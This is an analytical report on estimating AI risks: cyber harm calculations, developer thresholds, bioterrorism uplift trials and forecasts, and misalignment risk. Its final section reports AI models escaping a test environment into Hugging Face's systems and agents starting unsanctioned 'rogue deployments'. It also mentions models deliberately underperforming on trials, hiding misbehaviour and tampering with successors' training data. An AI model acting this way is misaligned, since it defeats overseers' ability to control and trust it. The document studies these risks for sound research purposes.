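Anterola and colleagues used a similar calculation in July 2026 to propose a common standard for all developers. Cyber risk is the only area where they calculate expected harm: they found too little evidence to do so for biological weapons, and they measure AI research by its rate of progress. For each of ten attack paths, they calculate

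expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then multiply the result by a number that depends on who can use the AI model. This multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, 2 if anyone can download it, and far below 1 if the developer checks each customer.

The researchers start from an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It was based on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The researchers then chose values for the ten paths that would add up to $500 billion. They call these values "author-calibrated priors for illustration"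 and say that only the total has outside support.

The largest contribution comes from the theft of passwords through fake messages. The researchers assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. They assume that AI adds a fifth more attempts, and that 12% of the extra ones succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion per year.

For an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the ten paths add up to $67.9 billion a year if the public has access:

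| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Only customers the developer has checked | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
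| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges cover only the uncertainty about the baseline. Anterola and colleagues haven't yet run a simulation that would include the rest.

They compare these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. The estimated harm from public access exceeds the benchmark throughout the range, and they consider this their only firm conclusion. It looks robust, because the central estimate would have to be 68 times too high to reverse it. But the benchmark is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so the conclusion means only that a publicly available AI model increases cybercrime by more than 0.2%.

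Much weaker AI models would exceed the benchmark too. Only two of the ten paths use the results of a hacking test. If a model fails that test every time, the calculation still gives $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from scams and common malware. A benchmark that every widely used AI model exceeds doesn't help decide which ones need extra safeguards.

The estimate for checked customers is more useful but less certain. It is about a third of the benchmark, so it would exceed the benchmark if the multipliers for this kind of access were a little over three times too low. The multipliers are guesses, ranging from 0.001 for amateurs, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for governments, which can pose as ordinary companies. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a target for auditors. A developer would have to show that its checks and safeguards remove 98.5% of the harm, reducing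 it from $67.9 billion to $1 billion.

### Two ways to get the total wrong

The $67.9 billion includes only harm from the extra attacks that AI makes possible. Criminals who were already active could also use the same AI model to succeed more often. In the password example, raising the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10% to 12% would add another $16 billion. Doing the same for all six paths where AI-assisted attempts succeed more often than ordinary ones raises the total to about $164 billion. The paper's general formula allows for this effect, but its central calculation leaves it out.

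Defenders also have AI, which would lower the estimate. Anterola and colleagues expect it to help most against scams and common malware, where large technology companies already use AI to protect their customers. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from those attacks, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of it. Almost all of the remaining $18 billion would come from break-ins at large companies.

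That remaining $18 billion depends on a single test result. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts, so the researchers assume that 60% of the extra attacks on large companies would succeed. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, and an earlier round of testing produced only three successes in ten attempts. A real network may also be harder to break into than a simulated one.

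Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same probability by multiplying SaferAI's figures for the stages of a ransom attack, which gives 8.4%. They note that this is about a seventh of their other estimate but don't resolve the difference. Using the lower figure would cut the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The 8.4% should arguably be lower still, because they left out two of SaferAI's nine stages, and including them gives the 6.4% in the ransom example. However, the 6.4% is for gangs without AI, so we can't use it to determine how likely gangs with AI are to succeed.

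### The thresholds developers set

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers, using documents published between April 2025 and February 2026:

| Developer and date | What triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
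| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important weaknesses |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The model can find and use serious unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to harm and OpenAI's refers to ability, so an AI model could cross one and not the other. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk limit, but it doesn't define "severe" numerically. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks and said the right threshold was not yet clear. It removed the category in the February version but continued to test for these abilities.

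The differences mattered in April 2026, when OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and gave some users special access. GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated attack in two attempts out of ten. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's published policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require precautions on the basis of cyber capability. Anthropic may have taken precautions anyway. Policies also change quickly, and Anthropic's had gone from version 3.0 to version 3.2 by the end of that month.

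Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that would have applied to both companies. If an AI model ever completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, its developer would have to add safeguards. The budget has to be fixed because models do better the longer they work, so a developer could otherwise avoid this requirement by stopping the test early. Higher levels would cover models that find unknown weaknesses by themselves and models that break into well-defended targets.

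This rule doesn't depend on the dollar estimates and is explicitly meant to stand even if they change. It is a capability threshold, and the harm calculation only provides background.

The rule also has a statistical weakness. The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run won't trigger the rule. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough, however many attempts there were. Conversely, a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and not triggering the rule. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, as they propose, helps only if the number is large. With 100 attempts, the same model would have less than a 1% chance of failing them all.

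### Asking for the total instead

All these calculations assume that experts do better when they answer many narrow questions than when they estimate the total damage directly. After SaferAI published its models, one critic argued that the opposite is more likely. The critic suggested that experts who know what a new AI model can do should say how much damage they expect it to cause in a year, and then explain why.

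The main reason is that multiplying separate estimates leaves out how people react. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Criminals may already have hit the easiest victims. An expert can take all this into account when estimating the total, but not when estimating one stage of one attack. The critic also thought it a bad sign that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they still disagree about the total, the disagreement has only moved into the structure of the calculation, which the organisers chose.

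SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts had found narrow questions easier to think about. When people estimate a total, each may have a different scenario in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or interpret the question differently. The researchers also pointed to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down gave better estimates, though they granted that these studies are old and may not apply. A defender also can't tell from a total alone which stage of an attack to work on.

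However, they conceded that they don't know whether the gain from asking narrow questions remains after the estimates are multiplied, and that they haven't compared the two approaches. Murray and colleagues had already acknowledged that splitting a question too finely can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for without thinking about it.

The critic's point about reactions can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to help criminals a little or a lot. If it helps a little, there are ten gangs and 5% of their attacks succeed. If it helps a lot, success attracts newcomers, and there are 40 gangs with a 15% success rate. For each attempt that a gang makes, the average number of successes is

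(10 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.15) ÷ 2 = 3.25.

Averaging the two inputs separately gives 25 gangs and a 10% success rate, which multiply to only 2.5. SaferAI's simulation preserves part of the link between the number of gangs and the success rate, because each run takes all its inputs from the same expert, and an expert who expects many gangs may also expect a high success rate. But it treats the inputs from any one expert as independent.

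The breakdown is better for finding where AI helps attackers most. But a limit applies to the total, and the critic has the stronger case on how to estimate that, because leaving out how defenders react could matter more than any error in a single stage. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would take little extra effort. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to do this and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed ones.

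### Checking the estimates against losses

Comparing the estimates with real losses should eventually show which are better, but SaferAI has not yet tested its models against incident data. Checking whether the world's losses rise as predicted is a weak test. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to one AI model is 14% of the $500 billion baseline, and the baseline's confidence interval spans a factor of ten. A 14% rise could not be detected with that much uncertainty unless someone repeated the estimate every year with the same method, so that most of the errors stayed the same and cancelled out between years.

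Official reports are more regular but cover much less. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about 3% of the global estimate, partly because the FBI counts only what people report to it. If the figure rose by 14%, the cause might be AI or might be more victims coming forward.

Losses also change a great deal for other reasons. Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. With a fall like that, total payments could stay flat even if the number of successful attacks doubled. Police operations also affect losses. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, shrank after the authorities disrupted it in early 2024.

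Checking the separate inputs is more promising. The ransom scenario implies that, without AI, about 128 of 2,000 attempted attacks would succeed each year. Insurers and the companies that help victims recover could count successful attacks of this type and record what they cost. They see far fewer of the failed attempts, so the success rate would remain uncertain. Attackers also rarely reveal whether they used AI. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act will fill some of these gaps.

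The test scores may go out of date before the loss data arrive. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best AI model solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks, and a model that could solve them all was hypothetical. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and rejected Cybench because its tasks were too easy to show differences between new models. Using SaferAI's table for later models will require harder tests, and experts will have to revisit the estimates.

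## Estimating the added risk of biological attack

Someone estimating the risk of biological attack has very few past attacks to learn from, whereas a cyber analyst can check parts of an estimate against thousands of real attacks a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine people killed by terrorists using biological agents between 1970 and 2019, five of them by the anthrax letters of 2001. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic on purpose.

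Expected harm is again attempts × chance of success × harm per success, but Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody has observed any of the three for a sophisticated biological attack. If an estimate is ten times too low, no record of yearly losses exists to show the error. Experiments provide only some of the missing evidence. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) attributes this to uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge (skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down).

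The possible harm also varies widely between epidemics. Righetti compared several estimates of the average death toll of an epidemic, and most fell in the range of 1–4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to 0.4–1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from a few events so extreme that there is little historical evidence of how often to expect them.

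### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The strongest evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

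The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They received safety training, materials and equipment, but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

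The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The AI group was thus 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

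Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

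Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows technique better than text does. Many participants also didn't use the models fully. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models. Later models are more capable, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so someone who completed the tasks still might not be able to make a virus from start to finish.

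### Uplift on paper

AI helps novices much more with written work. In an experiment with biosecurity problems, novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Anthropic has run its own trials in which people write laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of two that the company had set in advance. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model might also recognise the trial as a test and perform worse on purpose.

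The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. Otherwise, a developer could choose whichever kind of study gave the high or low number it wanted. The review also recommends separate figures for different users. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but even a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a beginner.

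### What forecasters expect

None of these studies measures the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, known as superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

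The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

If the first survey's forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, the median was still 0.3%. This may be because the two groups contained different people, or because forecasters thought less of the test once an AI model had passed it. A regulator who relied on the first survey would have used a figure five times as high as one who relied on the second.

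Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe this second survey, which also asked people to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The results were:

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
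| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' expertise doesn't seem to have helped them, but there were only 17, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. So they treat laboratory trials as evidence about epidemics, but a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only raise their estimate to about double the original 0.3%.

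The forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, and there is no record of past epidemics of this kind to show which are closer.

The 2025 survey also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards harder to get around, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase:

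(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%.

In rail terms, screening DNA orders is a barrier, so a developer could claim credit for it only if someone was responsible for it and monitored it. It is also hard for a developer to claim credit for its own safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether they are effective. The paper is from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Righetti also works.

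### From uplift to deaths

Righetti breaks the risk into parts instead of estimating it directly. The model covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes and releases a known virus. It compares today's risk with the risk if AI passed two capability thresholds. AI would have to enable an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it would have to help them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rated "satisfactory".

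These are Righetti's main inputs, with the value for today before each arrow and the value with AI after it:

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would get past other obstacles | Would try, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| People with science degrees | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
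| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's table labels the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the columns produce the stated totals only if it shows the share who would not be.

For people with science degrees who have help from AI, the inputs give

20 million × 0.11 × 0.26 × 0.06 per million ≈ 0.034 attacks per year.

Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.057 attacks a year. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, so the annual chance of such an epidemic is about 1.1%. The same calculation with today's values gives 0.16%. Righetti's simulations give nearly the same central figures, 1.05% (90% range 0.15% to 13%) and 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%).

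In the simulations, the median number of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This is a large number for such a small change in probability, and it comes from the size of the death toll. Righetti gives a simpler example. If the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people rises by half a percentage point, the added harm is

0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 deaths per year.

That is one extra epidemic every 200 years on average, which nobody could detect from the record. To kill more than 1,000 people a year with smaller attacks that each killed 100, terrorists would need to carry out more than ten a year.

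The assumed death toll matters just as much when Righetti adds a third AI ability, helping to discover viruses that could cause a pandemic like COVID-19. The chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because Righetti raises the assumed toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

Even these figures may understate the expected harm because they are medians. For the scenario without virus discovery, the 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the high values pull the average far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average is nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. A regulator who set a limit on expected deaths would need the average, which depends most on the high values, where the evidence is weakest.

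GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a similar method for malicious programs that spread by themselves. It could draw on real cases, such as the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, whereas Righetti had no deliberate epidemic to study. The GovAI report still describes all its estimates as highly uncertain.

### Three people in a hundred million

The first input to test against the rail robustness condition is the number of people who would try to start an epidemic, because Righetti expects it to be the hardest to estimate.

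Righetti assumes that easier methods would attract more attackers, and so doubles the rate for people with science degrees from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, an increase of three people in every hundred million. The rate for the "others" also doubles, which adds one person in every hundred million. If AI had no effect on willingness, the annual risk with AI would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%, and the risk that AI adds would fall by almost half. We could not determine which assumption is right from surveys or police records.

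The starting rate is just as uncertain. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from past attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and about 0.1 from publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents, so the choice of comparison changes the rate tenfold. The true number may also be higher than the public record suggests, because police don't publicise every plot they stop.

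Suppose that a regulator allowed AI to add 1,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's central estimates imply about 12,000 added deaths, so a developer's safeguards would have to prevent 92% of them. Six subject experts who reviewed the model gave their own estimates, and their medians rise by only 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000, so safeguards would have to prevent only half of the increase. The requirement changed this much even though the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably made them agree with it more than they otherwise would have.

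This estimate fails the robustness condition more clearly than the ransom estimate did. The problem there was choosing between two published statistics, whereas here the requirement depends on the intentions of a few people whom nobody can identify.

The model is more useful for deciding what to measure. In the model, for instance, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the laboratory success rate of people with science degrees rises to 10% and nothing else changes. If one in a million of them also attempted an attack each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. A government agency with access to intelligence might therefore learn more from watching for changes in intent than from another test of AI models.

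Researchers can also test whether AI has reached Righetti's laboratory threshold, an improvement of ten percentage points. A standard calculation from the counts in Hong's trial puts the effect of AI between a loss of ten points and a gain of seven. The models of mid-2025 were therefore probably below the threshold, especially since the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza. However, Righetti would allow three months rather than the trial's eight weeks. The trial was large enough to help test this threshold, though it was too small for researchers to learn much from it about the risk of an epidemic.

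### The evidence that is missing

Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum cyber standard for all developers but declined to propose a biological one. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI already helps a lot with the stages that mainly require information but, as far as anyone has measured, much less with those that require materials or practical skill.

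Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through one stage and a 1% chance of getting through another. Perfect help with the first stage would at most double the overall chance of success, while raising the chance at the second stage from 1% to 10% would multiply it by ten. A minimum standard therefore has to measure the hard stages, but most existing tests measure the easy ones.

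The hard stages may also be less of an obstacle than they look. If there are three independent ways through a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has a

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

chance of getting through. Experts disagree about how many alternatives attackers really have.

To set a number, Anterola and colleagues would need a test that covers the whole chain, that other organisations accept, and that models don't already score close to the maximum on. No existing test meets all three conditions. They would also need experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, collected in the same way for every company. With both, a simulation could trigger extra safeguards if it showed, for example, that AI might double the chance of success and that the gain came from the hard stages. The researchers present this as a future standard that nobody can apply yet.

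Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments already rely too much on the hard stages. They say tacit knowledge matters less than people assume, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult practical work. But it involved chemistry, not biology, and we can't infer from one success how many others tried and failed. In Hong's trial, more than nine in ten novices failed the core tasks, with or without AI. That is better evidence about typical beginners, though an attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer and wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

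### Deciding without a number

Developers have dealt with the missing evidence by taking precautions when they can't rule out a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its equivalent threshold.

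This approach needs no estimate of the number of attackers or deaths, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as rail law does. But the safeguards also block some legitimate questions from scientists, and the approach works only if the developer is willing to treat the threshold as crossed.

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns help for expert teams trying to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. In April 2026 the company judged that neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview had crossed it. The company acknowledged that on a literal reading of its policy, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. It rejected that reading as a poor match for the risks it meant the policy to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. It also found the lower threshold too vague to judge with confidence.

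Outsiders can't check a threshold if the developer decides what it means after seeing the test results, even if Anthropic is right about the risk. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. Instead, Anthropic is expected to make a compelling argument, when it releases the model, that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm.

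*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, criticises this dependence on a single company's choices. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic released early to selected companies and government agencies so that they could find and protect vulnerable computer systems. SecureBio thinks this worked only because Anthropic chose to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials worried about its safeguards and had to improvise a response. They would probably need far more warning of a dangerous biological ability, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing most software.

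## Estimating the risks of misalignment and loss of control

Righetti's estimate of the risk of biological attack depended on how many people would try to start an epidemic. Estimating the risk of misalignment requires predicting what an AI system would do against its developers' wishes, without police records or assassination statistics to start from. Published estimates of misalignment risk also often refer to different events.

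Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not always lead to this. A misaligned model may do nothing worse than cheat at a programming task, so we can infer little about how likely a catastrophe is from how common misalignment is.

### Different events under one name

In a pilot report on Anthropic's models, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, possibly much later. For example, a model could tamper with the training data of its successors.

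Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. It would count a model deliberately corrupting safety research, but not corruption caused by sloppy code. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the same exclusion in the company's August 2026 report, because incidental harm can be just as serious. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm was incidental.

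METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied an earlier stage of the problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one.

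In March, METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The two findings are compatible because agents that start a small rogue deployment would still have to do much more to cause a catastrophe, and people may find them and shut them down.

Expert surveys usually cover larger, more distant risks, such as human extinction by 2100. A 3% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.04% a year if the risk is constant. It is probably not constant, because most forecasters expect AI to become more capable. Someone could therefore believe the 3% figure and still think today's models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

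A regulator setting a limit would have to specify which systems it covers, what outcome counts, what period it applies to, and whether it includes honest mistakes. Two estimates that differ on any of these can't be compared directly.

### Four uncertain steps

One way to get a number is to break the catastrophe into steps, as Murray and colleagues did for ransom attacks. An AI system has to be capable of causing the catastrophe and have an aim that leads it to do so. Oversight then has to fail, and the harm has to be irreversible. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of a catastrophe is

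capability × harmful aim × failed oversight × irreversible harm.

These invented figures give each step a tenfold range:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is capable of causing a catastrophe | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| It has a harmful aim | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Oversight fails | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| The harm is irreversible | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| All four, per year | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

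The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. If the errors in the four steps are independent and every value in a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the results fall between about one in 130,000 and one in 760, still a 170-fold range. The average is about one in 4,300, more than double the middle value.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. If AI systems turn out to be more capable than the analyst expected, they will probably also be harder to oversee, and any damage they cause will be harder to undo. If all four estimates are always wrong in the same direction and by the same factor, the ranges in the table stay the same, but the average rises to about one in 920. Touzet and colleagues point out that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence.

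Developers can test capability much more easily than the other three steps. But once a system is clearly capable of causing a catastrophe, the first factor is 100%, and developers can narrow the estimate further only by measuring the other three steps better.

Anthropic's August 2026 report uses a similar breakdown. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company considers three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would appear in many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

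risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic then fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would the harm be prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

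Nobody can multiply words such as "low" without first giving them numerical values. Three "low" factors multiply to one in 1,000 if "low" means one in ten, but to one in a billion if it means one in 1,000.

The formula does make it easier to see where people disagree. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat likely" in the second row, because misalignment that appears in many situations could stay unknown only if Anthropic's checks had missed it. In that case the company probably wouldn't have prevented the harm either. This seems right, so the chance of prevention should be much lower for misalignment that has already escaped notice.

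Many of the claims also rest on the assumption that current models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that these claims would fail if the assumption were false. Rail engineers would call this a common cause of failure. Anthropic also expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

Anthropic would have called the risk very low based on its claims alone, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims.

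### What forecasters expect

Another way to get a number is to ask people to estimate the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts.

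| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
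| Sceptics in the 2024 study | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts in the 2024 study | The same | 20% |

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability twice as high for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI as for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. These medians are inconsistent, because the second event includes the first and so must be at least as likely. Different researchers answered each question, and mentioning a specific cause may have made the event easier to imagine.

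The format in which people answer can matter even more. Karger and colleagues also surveyed college-educated members of the public about the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but this difference is a reason to distrust any forecast of a tiny risk that comes from a single question.

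Researchers can check forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament's short-term questions and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts' smaller error gives little reason to trust their higher estimates of risk, because accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's long-term risk forecasts. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can also still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

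The 2024 study looked for short-term questions whose answers would narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates. One of the best questions participants found would be expected to narrow that 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can tell which forecasters to trust on extinction therefore still stands.

The limit determines whether the disagreement matters. If a regulator would tolerate a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, the sceptics' forecast is below the limit and the concerned experts' is far above it. The looser of the two FN rules gives a much lower limit for extinction, 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, more than ten million times higher, so both groups' forecasts exceed that limit.

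The survey forecasts cover every AI system built before 2100. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of one model would need to know how much that model adds to the risk, and the survey questions didn't cover this.

### The incidents of 2026

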